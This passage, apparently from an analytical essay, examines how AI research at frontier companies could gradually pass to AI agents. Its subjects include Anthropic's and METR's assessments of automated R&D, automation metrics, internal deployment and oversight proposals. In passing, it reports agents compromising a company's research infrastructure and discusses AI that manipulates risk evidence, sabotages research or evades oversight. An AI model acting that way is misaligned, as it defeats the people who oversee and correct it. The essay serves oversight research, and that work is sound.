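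A gradual handover would probably meet Anthropic's test of heavy reliance first. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company was using its best models extensively for research and engineering. But the company's planned response to heavy reliance is mainly to describe the risk. The rule about fully autonomous research would apply much later, because a laboratory could argue that research isn't fully autonomous as long as a person approves each project.

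### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic's record in 2026 shows how a company applies such a threshold when progress speeds up gradually. In its February risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Much of this evidence was not public.

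In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, with coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge their own productivity poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly for a gradual handover, the argument did not account for the danger from a large acceleration in research before AI could fully automate it.

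METR still agreed that the risk was very low, although it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. By May, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. This was good evidence about Opus 4.6, but some of it came from months of experience with the released model. A company deciding whether to give a new model more of its research can't wait for that kind of evidence.

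In its next report, published in August and covering models up to 15 July, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company sounded less sure than before and that its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though still by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative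 than "less than two".

This criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording made an uncertain judgement sound like a clear result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

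METR's staff had separately reviewed what the August report said about sabotage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. That reason weakens with each new model. Anthropic had the right to veto this review, though it removed nothing.

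Published estimates of the speed-up then rose in small steps. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's newest internal models. These estimates cover different sets of models, so they don't form a precise series, but they resemble the gradual approach in the invented laboratory, where no single release is decisive.

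Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the same passage in its filings:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had already failed to identify one in time in the past. It also said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
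- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and "what we expect from future models". Its current models were not the basis for this decision.

Between the last two filings, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, and Cotra concluded from it that the company had already crossed the threshold. The day before the final filing, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since Anthropic's is about a single model and Cotra's is about where the company's research is heading.

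The threshold therefore did respond to a gradual change, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Most available measures only reflect past work. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. In the invented laboratory, waiting for a 12-month average adds a delay of about six months, during which the pace rises from 2.0 to 2.4.

But relying on expectations makes the decision harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say when the acceleration it predicts would happen, how large it would be, or which models would cause it. METR saw forecasts for a future model but couldn't share them because Anthropic had redacted them. Outsiders know the company thinks it has met the threshold, but they can't judge how good its reasons are or whether it could have reached the same conclusion in August.

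### What changed after November

Anthropic initially responded mostly by assessing further. In the filing, the company said that it was still examining the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy doesn't require a pause when Anthropic meets the threshold.

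It does set out work for Anthropic, including ambitious security research projects that the company had launched by April. Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Its internal testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The logs are the most relevant measure for a gradual handover, because they could show which human checks had disappeared.

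Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even its chief executive couldn't use them to cause one. Anthropic also warns that by then AI might be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A company that has gradually delegated its safety testing to AI would find it especially hard to make this argument.

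Some of Anthropic's firmer commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If a risk report on such a model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

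It is unclear how these commitments apply after November. Anthropic has met the threshold as a company, but doesn't consider its newest released model to have crossed it. The commitments depend on identifying a particular model, which a threshold based on the pace of progress doesn't naturally do. The duty to delay would seldom apply anyway, since OpenAI is also openly pursuing automated research. Anthropic's next risk report, due by about mid-February 2027, will have to discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds and whether its safeguards meet the recommended standard, as every such report must.

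### Two thresholds from outside the companies

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point where losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the software engineers and researchers. Suppose AI makes everyone *u* times as productive. Without AI, the company would produce 1/*u* of what it does now. With AI but only half its staff, it would produce about ½. So it reaches the threshold when *u* is greater than 2, or somewhat earlier if it would lay off its less productive half.

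The invented laboratory reaches this point in month 10, over a year before it meets Anthropic's test of speed. Anthropic had reached it by March 2026 if its staff were right about their fourfold gain, but not if Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 was closer. Anthropic had very probably reached it by October. If progress was 1.7 times as fast because of AI, Redwood Research's formula implies a productivity gain of about 3.7.

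This threshold suits a gradual handover because it measures how much a company depends on AI, whether or not its overall pace has changed. For example, it would detect the laboratory that has run out of easy ideas. However, it relies on productivity estimates, which have been unreliable, and a company can reach it while people still make all the important decisions.

The second threshold concerns danger more directly. It requires that AI agents could improve enough within about a year to cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. The improvement would have to take only a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues think this threshold may never be met, because it depends on rapid improvement from better software alone.

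They make four recommendations:

| Before reaching | What a developer should be able to do |
|---|---|
| The first threshold | Understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its AI, without relying on AI to judge the evidence unless it has compelling reason to trust that AI |
| The first threshold | Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
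| The second threshold | Quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally |
| The second threshold | Prevent people and AI systems from stealing its critical software |

The first recommendation is the most relevant to the accumulation argument. The invented laboratory with the six approvals would have failed to meet it in July, when the people responsible for releases began reading agents' summaries instead of raw results.

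Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the thresholds are not binding. The paper also says most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In the laboratory whose researchers become 15% more productive with each model, only 14 months pass between the first threshold and the doubling of progress, so a company that waited for the first threshold would start too late.

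### What a rough line can do

A threshold can be useful even if nobody can measure it precisely, because it gives other people something definite to ask the company about. Without the factor of two, Anthropic could have written in every report that AI made research "significantly faster", and METR would have had no specific claim to dispute.

Setting a threshold in advance also makes people look for a change they don't expect. Mowshowitz writes that before METR's team investigated, it had not expected substantial acceleration. If Anthropic had planned to review its position only once experts were worried, it might have started the review later. Because its policy required regular reports on the threshold, staff and reviewers were already arguing about the evidence in the summer.

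The main objection is that a company can change its own threshold. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in February, April and July 2026, while its models were approaching it. It gave plausible reasons for the April and July changes, and neither change prevented it from saying in November that it had met the threshold. But a company under more pressure could find plausible reasons too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, even though people often got the impression that its commitments were binding. The earlier promise to pause was therefore weaker than it looked.

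Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that the threshold may come too late to be the only one, and that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. An early threshold would be most useful if it made the company check which human reviews its past approvals had relied on. Under the present test, Anthropic has to determine how fast its research is progressing and whether AI is the cause. It could answer both questions correctly without finding out that nobody reads the raw results any more.

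## What would mark the transition to autonomous AI research?

Even a company that has set thresholds for adding safeguards may not know whether its research still needs people. Forecasters have proposed several ways to tell.

### How much would progress slow without people?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI research would count as almost fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. At the time, she thought firing them would basically halt progress, and she gave a 10% chance that a company would meet this test by the end of the year. A month later, she wrote in the newsletter that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

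Cotra later described three stages, also in Planned Obsolescence, and placed the removal test between the last two. Let *h* be the share of progress a company would lose without its people, and let *m* be the share it would lose without its AI.

| Mark | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *h* < 100% | AI alone makes some progress, however slowly |
| Parity | *h* < *m* | Losing the people would do less harm than losing the AI |
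| Removal test | *h* < 25% | AI alone keeps more than three quarters of the pace |
| Supremacy | *h* < 0 | Research would go faster without people |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farmers who gave up their machines would probably lose well over 90% of their yields, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers, so farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Chess is past supremacy, because a person with a chess program can draw against another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

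Cotra considers her 25% line somewhat beyond parity, but the gap can be large. In June 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when research is running ten times as fast, OpenBrain's *m* is 90% and its *h* is 50%. OpenBrain is then well past parity but far from meeting the removal test. At Anthropic, if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, losing it would have slowed progress by 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41%. Anthropic would have been at parity only if losing all its researchers slowed progress by less than that. Losing them would probably have slowed it much more, since people still made most of the decisions.

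A company could estimate *h* on a smaller scale by leaving agents alone with one line of research for several months and comparing the results with a similar line that kept its staff. Cotra expected that agents without people would get stuck within weeks, which a trial of this length would reveal. The trial might miss slower failures, because agents could work for a long time on plans that people made before leaving.

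### Doing every job, or building a successor

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, defines the mark by what AI systems can do. It describes systems that could handle the entire development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new models, and could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Checking this would require showing that AI can do every one of these jobs, since a single exception would mean the mark had not been reached.

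This strict definition suits their question, which is whether AI progress could feed on itself without more or better chips. They argue that soon after such systems exist, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Better software might then produce dramatically more capable AI within months. Since a single job that still needed people could hold up the rest, it makes sense to place the transition at the point where no job needs them.

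Clark looks for a single event, in which a model trains its own successor from start to finish. This would be easier to observe than a company's general dependence on its staff, because someone could read one project's logs and count how often a person stepped in. He expects it to happen first with small models, since the leading ones cost far more and take hard work from many people.

PostTrainBench already tests part of this. Agents take small models that have had only their initial training and train them further to do better on various benchmarks. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25–28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that AI companies' own researchers had trained. Newer agents have come out since, and the test leaves out the initial training, the most expensive part.

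The successor also has to be better at AI research. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant a system improving its ability to improve, not just its performance at tasks. If a model trains a successor that translates better but is no better at research, the process stops there. An observer would therefore want to see the successor train the next model, preferably more than once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes research assistance from a reliable, sustained process of improvement.

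### A laboratory that approves everything

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI agents propose, run and write up every project, but a person has to approve each proposal before work starts. Last year, the staff approved 996 of 1,000 proposals. A few specialists also fix the largest training runs when they fail in unfamiliar ways, a task the agents do badly. The laboratory would progress 20% more slowly without its staff and 90% more slowly without its agents.

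| Mark | Does the laboratory meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Yes | The agents alone would keep 80% of the pace |
| Parity | Yes | Losing the staff costs 20%, losing the agents 90% |
| Removal test | Yes | 20% is less than 25% |
| Supremacy | No | The staff still add something |
| AI can do every job | No | The agents can't replace the specialists |
| A model trains its successor | Only at small scale | The agents train small models alone, but specialists rescued the latest flagship run |
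| AI has full authority | No | A person approves every project |

The marks conflict because they measure different things. Cotra's marks measure how much the laboratory depends on people, while Eth and Davidson's measures what AI can do. The last row, from Apollo Research's idea of complete Handoff, is about who is allowed to decide. If the staff threatened to quit over a dangerous project, the removal test would show how little leverage they had, but not whether the director could still order the agents to stop.

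It is also unclear how much the approvals achieve. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are bad, and *k* the share of bad proposals that the staff reject. If they never reject a good one, then

rejection rate = *q* × *k*

The laboratory's rejection rate is 0.4%. There may have been only four bad proposals, all of which the staff caught, or there may have been 40, of which the staff caught four and let 36 go ahead. Both cases give the same rejection rate, but planting flawed proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, would give an estimate of *k*.

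Even a reviewer who rejects nothing may influence what gets proposed. Agents may have learned what the staff refuse and propose less of it, just as writers who know an editor's taste send her fewer articles she would turn down. If the staff left, the proposals might get worse only gradually, in which case a short trial without the staff would underestimate the value of their review.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

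Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A system that improves itself needs a signal of what counts as better, and anyone who automates the process is relying on that signal to replace human judgement. He notes that recent gains in coding and maths owe a lot to training on problems whose answers software can check. Those gains don't show that models are getting better at the other things self-improvement would need. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until there is only noise. Agents trained the same way may keep returning to the same ideas.

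Some researchers avoid the problem by using "self" more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI helps with the research that produces better AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research system, including its people, as the thing that improves. On this account, a laboratory can have a largely closed loop while people still do a lot, as long as it evaluates and uses the AI's contributions efficiently. The laboratory that approves everything would probably qualify, since its approvals cause little delay.

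This answers Salvaggio's question about the word, but makes the term less useful for marking the transition. If the "self" includes the researchers, a human team that builds better software for its own use is also improving itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves "autonomous" for the stronger case, in which AI does much of the work with limited human direction, and stresses the need to specify how much people are involved and where.

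Salvaggio's point about signals is stronger than his comparison with a microphone. An AI laboratory can get feedback from the outside world. For example, agents trying to make training code run faster can time it to see whether they have succeeded. But many research goals have no comparable measure of success.

Suppose that three years ago, the staff of the laboratory that approves everything wrote the tests it uses to judge its models, and now they all leave. The agents can keep raising the scores for a while, but they still rely on the human judgement built into the tests. As the models outgrow the tests, higher scores mean less and less. The removal test measures progress on benchmarks, so it might show almost no slowdown during this time. A fairer version would also use new tests that outsiders wrote after the staff left.

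### Is there a transition at all?

A long series of small changes can add up to a transition to autonomous AI research, even if no single task makes the difference. Similarly, we can easily tell noon from midnight even though nobody can name the second when day becomes night.

AI research has clear cases too. A laboratory in 2019 where people designed the experiments and wrote nearly all the code was not autonomous. A laboratory would be autonomous if its staff had left two years ago and its models had kept improving just as fast on new tests. The change from one to the other is important, even if it takes years and nobody can agree on the date.

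People can also set a threshold by convention, as they do with the voting age. Cotra calls her 25% "pretty arbitrary" and notes that a different number would make the test more or less extreme. A slightly different threshold would often make little difference. For example, if the loss from removing people fell steadily from 100% to zero over four years, a laboratory would cross a 30% threshold in month 34, the 25% threshold in month 36 and a 20% threshold in month 38.

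The choice of milestone can matter much more. In the same example, the laboratory reaches adequacy almost at once but wouldn't reach supremacy until after the four years. Cotra warns that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast of how long it will take.

Adequacy still depends on an arbitrary number, even though any progress at all counts, because you have to decide how long you are willing to wait for that progress. Cotra imagines tens of thousands of today's agents writing horrendous code and perhaps advancing research a little over years.

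Nightfall is a loss of daylight, but the transition to autonomous AI research involves changes in a laboratory's dependence on people, its AI's abilities and its AI's authority. These can change at different times, so people would have to agree on which to measure as well as on a threshold.

Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last task holding up research could speed up progress dramatically, yet hardly change most measures of automation.

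An agreed line also wouldn't be enough to predict what happens after a company crosses it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

Because no single number captures all this, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, which Chan and colleagues sort into four groups:

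| Group | What a company would measure |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; how AI alone compares with people alone and with mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI under orders to sabotage research; misaligned behaviour in tests; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Survey | Staff views on how they use AI and how much it helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
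| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of human review; incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research |
| Organisational | The number, seniority and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; the share of research spending that goes to computing; which actions AI may take with or without approval |

Four of these bear most directly on whether research still needs people. The first compares AI alone with mixed teams of people and AI, which is a small-scale removal test. If agents do as well without people on a wide range of research tasks, people are adding little. A company can run this comparison before it delegates the work, so it can get early warning. But the results depend on which tasks are chosen and how skilled the human participants are.

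A list of permissions can also provide early warning, because it changes when a manager grants a permission, before agents have used it much. In the laboratory with the six approvals, the list would have shown all six on one page. It would be much less useful in the laboratory that approves everything, because agents there still need a person's approval for every project, so the list might not have changed in years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human approval may be "perfunctory".

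Their survey of high-stakes decisions would detect this. Each time people approve a large training run or a release, they would answer questions about AI's role, including whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes. The survey mostly confirms what has already happened, but a steady quarterly rise in AI's reported role could still give useful warning of where the company is heading. One weakness is that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

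The record of defects shows whether human review still reduces errors. Suppose 3% of AI-written analyses turn out to contain a serious error, whether or not a person reviewed them. The reviews might be worthless, or people might be reviewing the hardest cases. The company could find out by choosing at random which analyses people review. This metric is the slowest of the four because research errors can take years to come to light.

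Some of the other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Headcount may rise until just before full automation, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Computing's share of spending rises if agents replace researchers, but also if the company trains a bigger model. Chan and colleagues say many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so when they show a worrying trend, there may be much less time left to act.

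### Who could see the signs?

The staff may not notice the transition, even though they are closest to it. Cotra thinks that passing her removal test would feel to researchers like setting broad goals for teams of thousands of agents, which would then run the experiments. Each goal would represent years of work for several people. Researchers could easily feel more in charge than ever. In the laboratory that approves almost everything, each reviewer sees only their own approvals, so someone would have to add up the decisions to discover that the staff had rejected only four proposals in a thousand.

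People outside the company see much less. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to keep some of them internal permanently. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress rapidly feeds on itself, could then happen inside a company without the public or the government detecting it.

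*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that internal use is hard to see because the public can't find problems and press the company to fix them, as it can with a released model. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a system. CSET noted in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on signs of automated research.

Outsiders can see more now than in early 2025. Anthropic publishes its automation index, and METR's staff have worked inside the company, though Anthropic redacted much of their evidence. Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can estimate its headcount from sources such as LinkedIn and use its spending to estimate roughly how it divides its computing power. Neither estimate shows whether anyone still rejects the agents' proposals.

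AI's role in high-stakes decisions would be a more informative measure, but Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's strategy. They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But totals could hide the kind of company a government wants to find, one where people have stopped making the decisions. If one company adopted its agents' recommendations unchanged 99% of the time and four others did so 70% of the time, the average would be only about 76%.

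Stix and colleagues propose that before a company uses a system internally, it give selected staff and government agencies information about the system's abilities, test results and safeguards. They also propose that each company set up a board and a team to oversee internal use. The information would cover what the system could do when internal use began, but the company can come to rely on the same system much more over the following months. To detect this, an inspector would have to return later and ask how many of the system's last thousand proposals anyone had turned down.

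## Is anyone deciding, and who could?

OpenAI has announced a date for an automated AI researcher, so it is hardly drifting towards one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, chief executive Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that he thought it plausible the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program". If so, OpenAI's managers are delegating tasks to carry out a plan, and the accumulation argument may not apply to them.

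### How OpenAI judged its first target

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". Its definition of the target covers well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days and done under human direction, but the company gave no score that the system had to reach.

Many of OpenAI's published measurements concern how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

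OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) fairly objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. If OpenAI judges the 2028 target the same way, its announcement could come well before or well after its research stops needing people.

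### Is choosing a goal the same as approving the handover?

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by 2028 that would work under human supervision. Its plan leaves open whether and when to remove that supervision. OpenAI writes that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). It says that whether to go further must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

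Anthropic's stated aims are less definite. The company writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention and understanding (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

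The announced goals rule out one meaning of "without a decision", which is that the change happens unnoticed. Developers publish figures on it, their employees sign petitions about it, and Anthropic has described it to investors. The trend is hard to miss, though people could still overlook the month when research could first continue without them.

The other meaning, that no single approval covers all of the delegation, still holds. Amodei describes AI's part in improving AI as a broad spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor alone, and says "we need" a "principled way to draw a line" between the extremes. If he is still looking for that line, his company has probably not approved crossing it. A plan to automate research could even make it easier to approve tasks one at a time, because a manager who knows the company wants automated research has a reason to approve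 each one.

### Approving tasks together and reserving some for people

These measures could make the handover a decision:

| Measure | Who decides | On what information |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval of delegated tasks | The company's senior managers | Everything agents may do, and the human checks that each approval relied on |
| Reserved steps | The people who keep those steps | Proposals and results, many of them prepared by agents |
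| Embedded evaluators | The company, but outsiders can contradict it | Internal data and interviews |
| Laws on published safety practices | The company | Its own risk assessments |
| A waiting period for new models | The company, or a government agency if it becomes law | How much more capable the new model is |
| A coordinated slowdown | Several companies and governments | Evidence that the others are complying |

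Joint approval is the most direct answer to the accumulation argument, but no leading developer appears to have publicly adopted it. It would fit naturally just before a new model starts work inside the company, when managers are likely to hand over more tasks. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter commentary *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model (one of the most advanced) begins training or internal use.

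That would give reviewers an occasion to look at the whole pipeline, but they would also have to meet between models, since a company can start delegating much more to a model it already has. The review would be weak if the managers under pressure to deliver the next model ran it.

OpenAI comes closest to naming steps reserved for people. It lists the decisions people still make, including setting research priorities and choosing whether to pause or deploy a system. But the list only describes current practice and doesn't commit OpenAI to continuing it.

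High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, which seems to support the description, but planning doesn't take many words. If an agent writes 200 tokens recommending an experiment and 200,000 carrying it out, planning is about 0.1% of its output, even if the researcher always accepts the recommendation. A better measure would be how often people reject or substantially change what agents recommend.

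People at OpenAI have used at least one of the powers on the list. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Such a pause would disrupt a company much more if it depended entirely on agents, so the power to pause is easier to keep if people can still do some of the research.

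### Outsiders inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors, and METR now has staff at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations.

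Evaluators embedded in a company could find out whether anyone still reads the raw results, which an outsider could hardly learn from a published report. But they would have to ask, and checking compliance with safety commitments might not prompt them to. The company could help by giving them a list of its agents' permissions and a random sample of recent human approvals.

Evaluators also can't block anything. A bank supervisor can draw on a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR can mainly publish its findings, subject to Anthropic's redactions. According to Parekh, Amodei's later proposals include mandatory testing by the government or licensed third parties, who could block internal training as well as releases.

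### What existing rules require

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state.

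New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require companies to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These laws could reveal that a company had never considered the risks of internal use. But they let companies decide how much research to delegate, and a gradual handover might never produce an incident to report.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when assessing a model's risks. But the Act's duties for these developers centre on models they put on the European market, so the code probably has less effect on a model that a company uses only internally.

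The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers training as well as deployment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
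- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them

The board committee is the most promising layer of oversight for a gradual handover of research to AI, because it receives reports from several sources and its members are senior enough to refuse. But in Mascellino's account, the controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models accessing systems in unintended ways, with no separate provision for handing research to AI. To learn how much the company still depended on its researchers, the committee would have to ask on its own initiative.

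The accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on board committees, which they "will aim to" have meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

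### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve the model's safeguards.

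Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes that AI will be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of models, and that all progress stops during each wait. The rule would then delay that by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter, because the company can keep doing research with its older models. If a new model would make progress *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days costs the company

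*W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

| How much the new model speeds up progress | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 times | 1 day | 7 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has the most effect when a single model would cause a sudden jump, which fits Amodei's aim of preventing AI progress from "accelerating out of control". It would barely slow a laboratory whose models each speed up progress by 8% or less. A company might also avoid a legal waiting period by making many small improvements, none of which produces a model that counts as significantly more capable. The rule also doesn't limit what the company delegates after the wait.

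Safety and security research is exempt from Anthropic's 14-day wait. The exemption makes sense if the wait is meant to let safety catch up, but some research improves both safety and capabilities, so the company would have to decide which work qualifies.

OpenAI's experience in August shows how a company can adapt to a restriction on its newest model. After it tightened security for its Astra model, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that total use fell by only about 2%. Some of the new work may have been less valuable than the work it replaced.

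### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

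The statement's signatories want it to be possible to slow down if that becomes necessary, but they don't call for a pause. They leave open who would decide and on what evidence.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes that the next step after embedded evaluators be for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

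According to Quartz (2026), a pause on Anthropic's terms would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. This would be hard to check because a company can train models in private and, as OpenAI found, move computing power from one kind of work to another. If one developer refused to join, the others might not agree either.

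Competition law may be another obstacle, since agreements between competitors to hold back a product can be illegal. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Still, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

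In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might sincerely want a slowdown and still prefer rules that preserved its lead. This is a good reason to give the decision to a public body, although that body would still need information from the companies.

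### The case against slowing down

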